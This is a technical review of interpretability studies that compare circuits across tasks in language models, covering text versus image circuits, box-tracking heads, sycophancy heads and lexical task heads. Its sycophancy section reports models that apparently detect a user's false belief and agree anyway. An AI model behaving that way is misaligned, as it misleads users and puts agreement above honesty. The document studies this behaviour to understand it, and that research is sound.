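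The researchers built five tasks with a text version and an image version of each. In the text version of the counting task, the prompt lists seven objects and asks how many are of one kind, such as trees. The image version shows the objects and asks the same question. The other tasks are arithmetic, naming the color of the object at a given place in a row, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral. The models usually did better on text. Qwen2-7B-VL solved 99.2% of the arithmetic problems as text but 67.6% as images. The researchers wanted to find the source of such gaps.

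The researchers divided each prompt into three parts. The data positions hold the list or the image, the query positions hold the question, and the generation position is the last token, where the model produces its answer. A component in this study is an attention head or an MLP neuron at a particular position.

To find the circuits, Nikankin and colleagues estimated every component's importance with a fast approximation to activation patching. They then kept the smallest set of top-scoring components with a faithfulness above 80%. For a circuit $c$ and a task $T$, they defined faithfulness as

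$$F(c, T) = \text{average over prompts of } \frac{LD_c - LD_0}{LD_{\text{full}} - LD_0}$$

Here $LD_{\text{full}}$ is the full model's logit difference, $LD_c$ is the logit difference with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $LD_0$ is the logit difference with every component ablated. The ablated components take their values from a prompt with a different answer, so $LD_0$ is usually negative. A negative $LD_0$ makes this scale more lenient than the simple ratio $LD_c / LD_{\text{full}}$, which can be calculated for the names circuit from Wang and colleagues' results. For example, with invented values of 4 for $LD_{\text{full}}$ and −4 for $LD_0$, a circuit with a logit difference of 2.4 scores 80%, while the simple ratio would give 60%.

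### Measuring the overlap

To compare the text circuit $c_L$ with the image circuit $c_V$, the researchers divided the number of components in both circuits by the number in at least one. This is the intersection over union, or IoU. Large circuits overlap more by chance, so they also calculated the IoU of random circuits of the same sizes and rescaled the result:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|c_L \cap c_V|}{|c_L \cup c_V|} \qquad\qquad \text{normalized IoU} = \frac{\text{IoU} - \text{IoU}_{\text{random}}}{1 - \text{IoU}_{\text{random}}}$$

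If two circuits have an IoU of 16% and random circuits have an IoU of 5%, the normalized score is about 12%. Neurons far outnumber heads, so the researchers scored the two separately and averaged the results. A word in a list has no exact counterpart in an image, so across the data positions they compared only which heads and neurons appeared, not where they appeared.

On average, the two circuits shared only 18% of their components. The overlap was close to zero at the data positions, 12% at the query positions and 38% at the generation position. The 12% is the most surprising, because the question has almost the same wording in both versions.

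The measured overlap may be low partly because the circuits differ in size. If a circuit of 50 components lies entirely within one of 200, the IoU is 25%. The random baseline doesn't correct for this, because the formula still treats 100% as the maximum. The image circuit was larger than the text circuit in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task. For counting in Gemma-3-12B, the image circuit contained 20% of the model's components, compared with 5% for the text circuit.

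The search itself also adds differences. In the copying experiment by Makou and colleagues, the circuits in Pythia-1.4B had an average IoU of only 38.5%, even when they repeated the search on fresh samples of tokens of similar frequency. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 18% because they counted connections rather than components. Repeating the search within the text version alone would have given Nikankin and colleagues a more realistic maximum for the overlap.

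In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a set of connections in GPT-2 that performs the IOI task, then searched for a second set with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two sets contain 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share 96, an IoU of 4.1%. With either set kept and all other connections set to zero, the model scored the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt.

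However, removing either set from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, roughly what guessing between two names would give, even though more than 90% of the other set remained. Either the 96 shared connections are essential or the rest of the network interferes. Either way, a set that can do the task alone may not work as an alternative inside the full model.

### Swapping parts of the circuits

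Since low overlap is ambiguous, Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the parts are interchangeable. To test the query part of the counting circuits, they started with the text circuit and removed its components at the query positions. In their place they put the components that the image circuit has at the matching positions. They then ran text prompts through the model, ablated everything outside this hybrid circuit and measured its faithfulness. They did the same in the other direction, with image prompts and the text circuit's query part, and averaged the two results:

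$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[F\big(c_L^D \cup c_{V \to L}^Q \cup c_L^G,\; T_L\big) + F\big(c_V^D \cup c_{L \to V}^Q \cup c_V^G,\; T_V\big)\Big]$$

The letters $D$, $Q$ and $G$ stand for the data, query and generation parts, and $V \to L$ means that the researchers matched the image circuit's positions to those in the text prompt.

They rescaled this score too, so that zero corresponds to a hybrid with the same number of random components in the exchanged part, and one corresponds to the original circuits. The random baseline is important because some positions might hardly affect the answer, in which case any replacement, even a random one, would preserve faithfulness.

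Across the tasks, exchanging the query or generation parts had little effect on faithfulness, but exchanging the data parts reduced it to the level of the random baseline. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the query and generation parts do the same job in both versions, while the data parts do different jobs.

### What the swap leaves open

The researchers swap which components they keep, not the components' activations. Every component in the hybrid circuit still computes its output from the current prompt, so nothing from an image enters a run on text. The test therefore shows that, on text, the image circuit's query components can do the job of the text circuit's query components, and that the reverse holds on images, but it does not compare what happens on text with what happens on images.

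For example, both sets of query components might pass on the name of the object to be counted when the prompt is a list, but the region of the picture to examine when the prompt is an image. The swap would then succeed in both directions, even though the job differs between text and images.

Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by storing the query components' output on an image prompt that asks about bananas and inserting it into a text prompt that asks about trees. If the model then gave the number of bananas in the list, the components would be passing on the same kind of information in both versions.

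The swap provides good evidence of redundancy, because the image circuit's query components can support the text task even though most of them are missing from the text circuit. The search presumably left them out because other components were enough to reach 80%.

A stricter control would take the query part from an unrelated task instead of choosing components at random. Most random components probably contribute little to answering any question, so beating them is fairly easy. If the query part of the arithmetic circuit also worked in the sentiment task, the exchanged parts might only provide general processing that many tasks need.

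The failed exchange at the data positions shows that the components that process images can't replace the ones that process a list of words. But the two sets of components could read different inputs and still supply the same information to later components. In terms of the three parts of a role, they would differ in what they respond to and agree in what they write.

Another experiment by Nikankin and colleagues suggests some agreement of this kind. They found that the vectors at the image positions gradually become more similar to those for the matching text, mostly in later layers, after the model has already moved much of the information to other positions. They therefore ran each image prompt once, stored the later-layer vectors at those image positions, and inserted them into earlier layers during a second run. Accuracy on image questions rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing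 about a third of the gap with text.

The extra processing alone might have caused the gain, so the researchers repeated the procedure on text prompts, where the gain was smaller in about 79% of cases. They also chose the layers that worked best for each task, so the 4.6-point figure is probably somewhat high. Still, the result suggests that the data components eventually write image information in a form the rest of the model can use, which makes it less likely that their job is completely different.

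### Described objects and added objects

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two circuits that both work on text. Each prompt describes the contents of seven boxes, sometimes changes them, and ends with an unfinished sentence about one box. A shortened version is "The apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1. Put the watch into Box 1. Box 1 contains the". The model should name both the peach, which was there from the start, and the watch, which was added later. The researchers traced one circuit for objects in the initial description and another for objects added later.

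Most of their results are for CodeLlama-13B, a language model further trained on code. It gave the complete contents of the box for only about 19% of these prompts, because it usually named either the described objects or the added ones but rarely both. Its most likely first word was a correct object 91% of the time, so Tang and colleagues studied that first word and used only prompts where it was correct.

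They looked for four groups of heads that earlier work had identified in prompts without any changes. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) names three of them value fetchers, position transmitters and position detectors. Haklay and colleagues call the fourth group structure readers. Tang and colleagues label the groups A to D, starting from the answer and working backward. In the order in which they act, they are:

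| Group | Where the heads act | What they do | Heads in the two circuits (described, added) | Shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, structure readers | The box label in the phrase about the object | Collect the object's position in the text | 10, 21 | Few |
| C, position detectors | The box label in the final question | Attend to the earlier label and pick up the position | 25, 40 | Few |
| B, position transmitters | The last token | Pass the position to group A | 26, 20 | Many |
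| A, value fetchers | The last token | Attend to the object and raise its logit | 45, 37 | Most |

For the peach, group D collects the information that this phrase contains the second object in the description. Group C finds the phrase by its box label, and group B brings the object's position to the last token. Group A then attends to the second object and copies "peach". The first three groups pass along the object's position rather than the word itself.

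Tang and colleagues measured the overlap differently from Nikankin and colleagues. They divided the number of shared heads by the size of the smaller group, so a group that is entirely within a larger one scores 100%. For example, in Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model they also studied, the final circuit for added objects has four heads in group B and the circuit for described objects has 16. If all four were among the 16, this measure would give 100% and the IoU would give 25%.

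### Exchanging one group at a time

To test whether the groups are interchangeable, Tang and colleagues adapted Nikankin and colleagues' swap. In the circuit for described objects, they replaced one group of heads with the corresponding group from the circuit for added objects. They set the output of all heads outside this hybrid circuit to averages, then checked whether the described object, such as the peach, was still among the model's two most likely next words. They also ran the reverse test, putting a group from the circuit for described objects into the circuit for added objects.

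The two versions of Group D were the most interchangeable, even though they share few heads and act on different phrases. Tang and colleagues concluded that both do the same job, connecting an object to a box label. The two versions of Group A share the most heads but were less interchangeable. The heads that differ between them may matter more for one kind of object than for the other.

The results for Gemma-2-2B show even more clearly that overlap doesn't predict the outcome of a swap. As in CodeLlama-13B, the two versions of group C share few heads, and so do the two versions of group D. Exchanging group D preserved much of the performance, but exchanging group C did not. The two versions of group C seem to favor different kinds of objects.

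This swap has the same limitation as the one for images. It changes which heads are kept but doesn't move their activations, so it shows that one version of group D can do the other's job in a given circuit. It doesn't compare what the two versions write when each processes its own kind of phrase.

Tang and colleagues compared the hybrids with the intact circuits and the full model but don't describe a random baseline for the swap. Without one, group D could seem interchangeable partly because the answer depends less on it. A head could also belong to more than one group. In Haklay and colleagues' list for Llama-7B, two of the five structure readers are also position transmitters. If groups overlap in the same way in CodeLlama-13B, removing a shared head from group D might not remove its contribution, because the head would still be in group B.

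A separate experiment supports the proposed role of group D for added objects. Tang and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict from the vector at a box label whether a given object was in that box. They then erased the directions the classifiers relied on. Doing this in a few early layers at the box label in a "put" phrase made the model omit the added object while still naming the others. The model therefore seems to need a link between object and box at the place where group D acts. They trained the classifiers on both descriptions and changes, which suggests that the link has a similar form in both, but they report the erasure result only for phrases that change a box's contents.

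### Position information in the same directions

The activations at the last token provide more direct evidence. Tang and colleagues tested whether the two circuits send position information to group A along the same directions in the residual stream. They used pairs of prompts in which both the objects and their positions differ.

One prompt describes an apple in Box 1, then a piece of jade in Box 2. A map then goes into Box 3 and a photo into Box 1, so the correct answers for Box 1 are the apple and the photo. The other prompt also asks about Box 1, but the answers are an orange, which is the second object described, and a pear, which is the first object added.

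The researchers stored the vector at the last token of the orange-and-pear prompt and inserted it at the same place in the apple-and-photo prompt. The answer then depends on what the vector carries:

| Information in the inserted vector | Described object | Added object |
|---|---|---|
| Neither position nor word | Apple | Photo |
| Position | Jade | Map |
| The word itself | Orange | Pear |

Inserting the whole vector in the middle layers made the model choose the jade and the map in at least some of the prompts, so the vector in those layers carries positions for both kinds of objects.

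To find the directions responsible, the researchers split the vector into a set of candidate directions and learned which ones to insert. For each direction $i$, a mask value $m_i$ is 1 if they insert it and 0 if they don't. For described objects, the aim in this example is to make

$$\text{logit}(\text{jade}) - \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

as large as possible. The second term penalizes every direction in the mask, so the result should contain only those that help. A second mask, for added objects, uses the logit of "map" instead.

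Each mask worked about as well for the other kind of object as for its own, and in both cases the effect was close to that of inserting the whole vector. If the circuits sent positions along separate directions, the mask for "jade" would have changed the described object but left the added object alone. The two masks also shared many directions, especially in layers 15 to 25, where the model uses the position information. There was a similar match for the word itself in layers 30 to 40 and for positions in Gemma-2-2B.

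This test is stronger than the swap because it moves information between prompts and predicts a specific wrong answer. Its main limitation is that it covers only the vector at the last token, after group B has written to it, and the two circuits already share many heads in groups A and B. The shared directions therefore show that the circuits have converged by this point, but not that the two versions of group D, which act much earlier and at different tokens, write the same thing.

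The candidate directions came from 500 prompts that described the boxes without any later changes, so they might not include a direction that matters only for added objects. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the masks also recovered most of the effect of inserting the full vector for added objects. A random mask of the same size would still be a useful comparison, since a mask with many directions could carry both kinds of information even if the two kinds were partly separate.

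### Three standards for the same job

The tests differ in what the researchers exchanged, and therefore in what it means for two sets of components to do the same job.

| Test | What changes | Comparison | Standard for "same job" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a circuit, Nikankin and colleagues | Which heads and neurons remain active | Random components and the original circuits | Same effect on the answer |
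| One group of heads, Tang and colleagues | Which heads remain active | The intact circuits and the full model | Same effect on the answer |
| Learned masks, Tang and colleagues | Some directions of the activation at the last token | The whole activation, and the other kind of object | Position information in the same subspace |

The weakest standard for saying two sets of components do the same job is that they have the same effect on the answer, since they can produce the same answer by sending different signals. A shared subspace is a stronger standard, because later components can read both signals in the same way. The strictest standard is interchangeable outputs, meaning that researchers can replace one set's output with the other's and predict the new answer. Neither study tested this for the components with low overlap.

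The two swaps also test somewhat different things because they use different ablations, and, as Miller and colleagues point out, the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation. In the image study, the ablated components carry values from a prompt with a different answer, so the hybrid circuit has to overcome evidence for a wrong answer. In the box study, they carry average values, so the circuit only has to supply the information that the averages lack. A swap that works with averages might therefore fail when the ablated components carry evidence for a wrong answer.

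*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* shows that the outputs of whole groups of heads can be exchanged between models. The researchers took outputs from two fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B and inserted them, one group at a time, into the original model as it answered questions about boxes. The value fetchers' output alone raised the original model's performance to that of the fine-tuned models, and the position transmitters' output also improved it considerably. The original model could therefore use signals computed by a different version of the same heads.

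For group D in CodeLlama-13B, the equivalent test would take the group's output at the box label of a "put" phrase and insert it at the label of a described object. If both versions write positions in the same form, the model should look for the described object at the added object's position.

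## Heads shared by sycophancy, lying and opinion agreement

The box experiment used masks to compare the combined signal of many heads at the last token. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) instead compares what each head writes in two tasks. It studies heads that are active both when a model responds to a user's false belief and when it judges a false statement.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model correctly answers that T. rex lived closer in time to humans than to Stegosaurus. When the user asks whether it is sure, the model apologizes and reverses its answer.

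A sycophantic model may miss the user's error, or it may detect the error and agree anyway. Pandey argues for the second explanation, on the grounds that the same heads carry a "this is wrong" signal whether or not a user is involved. The argument therefore depends on the heads doing the same job in both cases.

### The prompts and the importance measure

Pandey compared four tasks, each with two contrasting conditions:

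| Task | Prompt | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user states an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" | Wrong or right answer |
| Judging statements | The model has to say whether a statement is true or false | False or true statement |
| Instructed lying | The prompt tells the model to assert a wrong answer, or to answer truthfully | Dishonest or honest instruction |
| Opinion agreement | A contested claim, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza" | Agreement or disagreement |

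Pandey calls the second task "factual lying", although the model only judges the statement. The first two tasks use different trivia questions, so a head can't rank highly in both just because it responds to particular names.

For each head $h$ and task $t$, Pandey averaged the head's output at the last token of the prompt in each condition and took the difference:

$$\Delta_h^t = W_O\left(\bar v_h^{+} - \bar v_h^{-}\right), \qquad \text{importance} = \lVert \Delta_h^t \rVert$$

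Here $\bar v_h^{+}$ and $\bar v_h^{-}$ are the average vectors that the head gathers from earlier tokens in the two conditions, and $W_O$ determines what the head writes. The direction of the vector $\Delta_h^t$ is the head's write direction, and the vector's length measures the head's importance.

Pandey then compared the top heads for sycophancy with the top heads for judging statements. Each list contained about the square root of the model's total number of heads, so two random lists would share about one head. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the lists shared 13 of 15. Across twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%.

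Pandey ran a control on Gemma-2-2B to test whether this overlap is specific to judging correctness. When the true-or-false task was replaced with another factual task that required such a judgment, the overlap stayed at 13 of 15 heads. With a task that didn't require one, it fell to 5 of 15. That is still more than expected by chance, so part of the overlap comes from heads that are active in many tasks.

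The importance measure shows how much a head's output changes, but not how much that change affects the answer. Pandey checked the measure by activation patching in three small models, ranking the heads by their effect on the answer. By this ranking, the two tasks shared 10 of their top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only three in Llama-3.1-8B, where they had shared 21 of 32 under the original measure.

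The overlap between sycophancy and instructed lying is smaller. It was 74% in Qwen3-8B but 27% in Gemma-2-9B and 25% in Phi-4. In Gemma-2-2B it was 6 of 15 heads, barely more than 5 of 15 in the control without a correctness judgment. The instructed-lying prompts also differ in what they tell the model to do, so some of these heads may respond to the instruction rather than to the falsehood.

### Comparing what the heads write

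A head can be equally important in two tasks and write unrelated things in them. Suppose, with invented numbers and only two dimensions, that a head's output differs by (3, 0) in the sycophancy task, (2.4, 1.8) in the true-or-false task and (0, 3) in the opinion task. All three differences have length 3, so the head is equally important in each. The cosine separates them:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

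The cosine is 0.8 between the first two differences and 0 between the first and the third. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated (orthogonal) directions, and −1 means opposite ones.

Pandey calculated this for the 20 most important heads in each of six models. The average cosine between the sycophancy and true-or-false tasks ranged from 0.43 in Qwen3-8B to 0.81 in Gemma-2-2B. In Gemma-2-2B, all 20 heads had cosines above 0.5. Each of the other five models had at least one head with a negative cosine, and the lowest in Qwen3-8B was −0.27. The average therefore supports a claim about the heads as a group, but not about every head.

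Moderate cosines can also arise by chance, because activations vary mostly along a few directions. Pandey estimated this effect for the residual stream as a whole by shuffling the condition labels. The 95th percentile of the shuffled cosines was between 0.30 and 0.50, depending on the model. The real cosines exceeded that percentile in all six models, but by only 0.06 in Llama-3.1-8B.

One excluded model, Gemma-3-27B, shows why comparing directions is necessary. Eight of its top 15 heads were the same for both tasks, but the average cosine between their directions for the two tasks was 0.06. Heads in its first layer have outputs about 100 times larger than those in other layers, so they dominated both rankings even though they wrote in different directions for each task.

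### Comparing the connections

Path patching tests the third part of a role, what a component's output does to later components. Pandey patched head outputs from prompts with the right answer into matching prompts with a wrong answer, one connection at a time. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections in the sycophancy task and in the task of judging statements had a correlation of 0.993. For 216 connections common to these two tasks and instructed lying, the pairwise correlations were between 0.973 and 0.996. Results for Phi-4 were similar.

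These correlations are much stronger evidence of functional reuse than the overlap in heads, but they have two limits. A correlation compares the pattern of effects but not their overall size, so it would be just as high if every connection mattered ten times less in one task. A few very strong connections can also produce most of the correlation.

All of these patches also stayed within one task, so they don't show that later components could use a head's output from a true-or-false prompt in place of its output on a sycophancy prompt. The closest experiment to a cross-task test was on Mistral-7B, where Pandey removed one task's direction from the residual stream and measured the effect on the other task. Removing the true-or-false direction reduced sycophancy by 14%. Removing the sycophancy direction increased the model's separation of true from false statements to 1.11 times its original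 size. If both tasks depended on one common signal, each removal should have weakened the other task's behavior.

### Opinions: the same heads, a different direction

Many of the heads most important for sycophancy and judging statements are also among the most important for opinion agreement, even though the opinion task has no right answer and a signal that a statement is false should not help with it. The three tasks shared 23 of their top 34 heads in Qwen3-8B and 4 of their top 15 in Gemma-2-2B.

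However, the opinion direction differs from the direction for factual correctness, with a cosine below 0.14 in absolute value in every model tested. Setting the shared heads to zero had small and inconsistent effects on opinion agreement. It moved Gemma-2-2B slightly toward agreement but reduced Llama-3.3-70B's agreement rate by 6.5 percentage points.

These heads show locational reuse without functional reuse. They are active in all three tasks, but their output for opinions differs from their output for facts and has no consistent effect on whether the model agrees with an opinion. A researcher who knew only which heads were shared would wrongly predict that ablating them makes a model agree more with opinions about pizza, as it does with statements about trivia in Gemma-2-2B.

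The directions may differ partly because the prompts contrast different things. The factual prompts compare wrong answers with right ones, while the opinion prompts compare agreement with disagreement, so the two directions could be orthogonal even if a head treated facts and opinions alike. The opinion direction is also only indirect evidence of what the shared heads write, because Pandey defines it from the whole residual stream, to which every component contributes.

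In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) used the same contrast for facts and opinions. They compared conversations in which the model gave in to the user with ones in which it held its position, and found one direction for false claims and another for opinions. The two directions had a cosine of −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B, which agrees with Pandey's result, but 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B. Adding the opinion direction to Gemma's activations changed how often the model gave in to false claims about as much as adding the factual direction did. The separation between facts and opinions thus depends on the model as well as on the contrast.

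A behavior can also have a compact representation in the residual stream without having a dedicated set of attention heads. *Gotta Catch them all (2026)* compares three forms of sycophancy that share most of their heads, and the form with the most compact representation has no heads of its own.

### The same signal, a different contribution

Pandey set the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero. The model then agreed with 81% of false beliefs instead of 28%, while its accuracy on true-or-false questions went from 69% to 70%. Pandey's main inference from this result is that these heads control deference rather than knowledge.

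This result complicates the claim that the heads do the same job in both tasks. If the model relied on their signal to judge statements, removing it should have reduced accuracy. The heads may carry the same signal in both tasks, in that their output differs in the same way between wrong and right statements, but contribute differently to the answer. The cosine between write directions tests whether the signal is the same, and ablation tests whether the model's answer depends on it.

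Path patching showed that the shared heads can affect the answer to a true-or-false question. The unchanged accuracy suggests the model can answer just as well without them, perhaps because other components supply the same information. In the sycophancy task, Gemma-2-2B apparently needs them to disagree with the user.

Overall accuracy could also stay the same even if the model's answers changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model correctly judges 70 of 100 true statements and 70 of 100 false ones. If silencing the heads makes it say "true" more often, it might get 95 of the true statements right but only 45 of the false ones, and its accuracy would still be 70%. The same tendency to say yes would make it agree with false beliefs more often, so the heads would be making a similar contribution to both tasks. *The Truth Was Never Gone (2026)*, a study of truth classifiers, recommends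 reporting a model's reliability separately for true and false statements. That would show whether this had happened, and so would measuring how often the model agrees with users who are right.

Results varied in the other models. In Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy fell only from 68.5% to 67.5%. In Qwen3-8B, it stayed at 50%, which is what guessing would give on an equal mix of true and false statements, so there was no above-chance accuracy to lose. Silencing the shared heads in Qwen3-8B also reduced sycophancy by 61 percentage points, whereas in Gemma-2-2B it increased sycophancy. Evidently, silencing shared heads can have a larger effect than silencing random or norm-matched controls and still raise sycophancy in one model while lowering it in another.

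In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the outputs of the 57 shared heads with averages had no clear effect on sycophancy. Removing the sycophancy direction from the whole residual stream raised sycophancy by 10.5 points, so the direction affects sycophancy but doesn't depend on these heads alone. Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same pretrained weights but updated post-training, agreed with 3.5% of false beliefs, compared with 39% for Llama-3.1-70B. The overlap between tasks hardly changed, from 57 to 51 of 72 heads. Post-training can therefore change how much a model agrees while leaving the shared heads largely in place.

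The shared heads also don't seem to detect the error themselves. In Gemma-2-2B, the most important ones attend to the same punctuation and template words whether the user is right or wrong. The vectors they read must already differ between the two cases, so earlier components detect the error and these heads pass that information on.

### Whether the model notices the error

The measurements only partly support the claim that models detect a user's error and agree anyway. Pandey averaged each head's output over all prompts with a false belief, but Gemma-2-2B disagreed with the user on most of those prompts. A strong average signal could come mainly from the prompts where the model detected the error and rejected it.

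Pandey did separate resisting runs from sycophantic ones in another analysis, which converted the residual stream at each layer into a score for the right answer. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between the two kinds of run was largest in the later middle layers and then shrank. Pandey interprets this as the model reaching the right answer and then overriding it. But the large gap shows only that the right answer already scored lower in the sycophantic runs than in the resisting runs in those layers, not that the sycophantic runs favored the right answer in any earlier layer.

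Qwen3-8B provides better evidence because it agreed with every false belief in the held-out prompts, so no resisting runs could account for its signal. Pandey trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads one direction of the activations, to separate wrong from right beliefs in this model. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.85 when applied to the true-or-false task. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At least in this model, the activations differed between false and true beliefs even though the model accepted both.

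### The dispute over a shared truth direction

Two earlier studies found that sycophancy and truth had much less in common. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements and tested them on sycophantic answers. The probes' AUROC was 0.62 in the chat version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.59 in the chat version of an 8-billion-parameter one. Before chat training, it was 0.74 in both models.

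Genadi and colleagues compared probes on individual heads in Gemma-3-4B. The average cosine similarity between the sycophancy direction and a known truthfulness direction was −0.22, and only 32% of the top 32 heads were the same for both. Consistent with this, shifting the heads' activations along the truthfulness direction made the model's answers more accurate but didn't change its sycophancy rate, while shifting them along the sycophancy direction reduced that rate.

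Pandey replies that trained probes pick up details specific to each task, whereas a difference of averages captures what the tasks have in common. On this account, the full probes are nearly orthogonal (cosine about 0.1), yet the shared part transfers well (AUROC 0.83 in Gemma-2-2B). But the paper's appendix describes the probe behind the AUROC as a logistic regression on the full residual stream, the same type that Ying and colleagues used, so the type of probe can't explain the disagreement.

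Pandey attributes Genadi and colleagues' result to differences in prompt format, which identical templates would avoid. But Pandey's own templates for sycophancy and for judging statements also differ. Pandey points this out elsewhere in the paper to argue that a shared template doesn't cause the overlap.

A simpler explanation is that the studies measured different things:

| Case | Pandey's label | Ying and colleagues' label |
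|---|---|---|
| User is right, model keeps its answer | Right belief | Honest |
| User is wrong, model keeps its answer | Wrong belief | Honest |
| User is wrong, model changes its answer | Wrong belief | Sycophantic lie |

Pandey's direction represents whether the user is wrong, which separates the first row from the other two, while Ying and colleagues' direction represents whether the model gave in, which separates the last row from the other two. Genadi and colleagues compared only cases where the user doubted a correct answer, so those cases would all get the same label under Pandey's scheme. A model could use one direction for false statements in every task and still have a separate direction for giving in.

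Ying and colleagues also accept a shared direction, concluding that general and task-specific truth directions exist side by side. When they trained a probe on all their datasets together, it worked well on each one, including sycophancy. But shifting the activations along the general direction made Llama-3.1-8B slightly worse at preferring right answers, while shifting them along most of the specific directions helped. This is another case in which information common to many tasks may contribute little to the answer.

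They also question the ordinary cosine as a measure of similarity, because it gives equal weight to directions along which activations hardly vary. Their alternative weights each direction by its variation in the test data, using the covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\cos_\Sigma(a, b) = \frac{a^\top \Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma\, a}\,\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma\, b}}$$

This version explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It was designed for probes, so it doesn't apply directly to a head's output. Still, a low ordinary cosine, including the 0.1 in Pandey's reply, is weak evidence that two probes have nothing in common.

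Transfer also depends on the prompt. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs (2026)*, probes trained on one kind of arithmetic statement transferred poorly to factual statements. When the prompt told the model to assess whether the statements were true, the AUROC rose to 0.96. Poor transfer under one instruction therefore doesn't prove that the two tasks use separate signals.

### Heads that carry the user's opinion

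*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of Pandey's method. It argues that the heads Pandey found probably reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion, because Pandey contrasted wrong opinions with right ones. It instead compares prompts that state a wrong opinion with prompts that state none.

To separate the effect of the opinion from the effect of a changed answer, they added prompts without an opinion in which the right answer had a different letter. In Llama-3.1-8B, heads from layer 17 onward mattered whenever the answer changed, whether because of an opinion or because the right answer had a different letter. A few earlier heads mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. Ablating these "opinion heads" substantially reduced sycophancy and left accuracy largely intact. Pandey's ablation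 in Gemma-2-2B increased sycophancy, as one would expect if the opinion heads carry what the user believes and the heads Pandey ablated carry the information that the belief is wrong.

Eight of the ten most important opinion heads were the same when the model answered in its own words instead of choosing a letter. Eight were also the same when the user described the answer without naming it. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found a similar result for four kinds of misleading cue in multiple-choice tests, including a user's suggestion and a fake earlier answer by the model. In two models, they chose heads using three kinds of cue and restored those heads' normal outputs on the fourth, which reversed 60% to 98% of the wrong answers that cue had caused. These heads played only a modest role when the model answered freely, so part of their job may be specific to choosing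 among options.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, only four of the top ten early heads were the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?" as when the user stated an opinion. Several of the other six carried the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. Genadi and colleagues studied doubt without a stated opinion, while Pandey studied stated beliefs, so their lists of heads might differ even if they had used the same labels and model.

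## Heads that name the task in Llama 3.1

Pandey measured the angle between a head's outputs in two tasks, which shows how similar the outputs are but not what they mean. Some heads' outputs can be translated into readable words, which allows a more direct comparison. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found heads in Llama 3.1 whose output describes the task the model is performing. They tested whether these heads produce the same output when a prompt states the task and when it only gives examples.

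An instruction prompt states the task, as in "The capital city of Japan is". An example prompt leaves the model to infer it, as in "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". The answer is "Tokyo" in both cases, but models can do much better with one wording than another. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at giving antonyms for the same set of words varied by up to a factor of four between prompts. Yang and colleagues asked whether the model uses different components for such prompts or the same components to different degrees. They studied 17 simple tasks in several models, and their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 1,024 attention heads.

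### Decoding a head's output

A transformer computes its logits by multiplying its final vector by a matrix, $W_U$. A method called the logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from an earlier point in the model. Yang and colleagues applied it to the output of a single head, $a$, at the last token of the prompt. Leaving aside a normalization step, the calculation is

$$\text{scores} = W_U\, a$$

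The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that the head's output would promote if it reached the end of the model unchanged. For some heads, these tokens describe the task. Head 25 in layer 16 (16.25) is an example:

| Head | Prompt | Some of the highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16.25 | "The capital city of Japan is" | "cities", "towns" |
| 16.25 | "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" | "cities", "towns" |
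| 16.25 | "The company that produces Mini E is" | "companies", "firms" |
| 13.22 | "The antonym of push is" | "opposite", "reverse" |
| 13.22 | "dog: dogs; shoe: shoes; mouse:" | "multiple" |

To identify such heads systematically, the researchers wrote a list of descriptive words, $D$, for each task. The list for capitals includes "city", "cities" and "capital", and the list for antonyms includes "opposite" and "reverse". A head counts as a lexical task head for a set of prompts $P$, all in one style, if at least one of its ten highest-scoring tokens is on the list in at least 10% of the prompts:

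$$\frac{\big|\{x \in P : \text{top}_{10}(x) \cap D \neq \varnothing\}\big|}{|P|} \ge 0.1$$

This criterion is lenient because a head can qualify even if it fails to produce a descriptive word in nine out of ten prompts. In instruction prompts, a head could also qualify just by copying a word from the prompt. For example, head 23.6 decodes to "capital" on "The capital city of Japan is". Copying is a less likely explanation for heads that also qualify on example prompts, which usually don't contain the descriptive words.

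### The same heads in both prompting styles

Yang and colleagues made separate lists of heads for instruction prompts and example prompts, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads appeared on both lists. Yang and colleagues don't specify the denominator, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 78% overlap between the name and color tasks.

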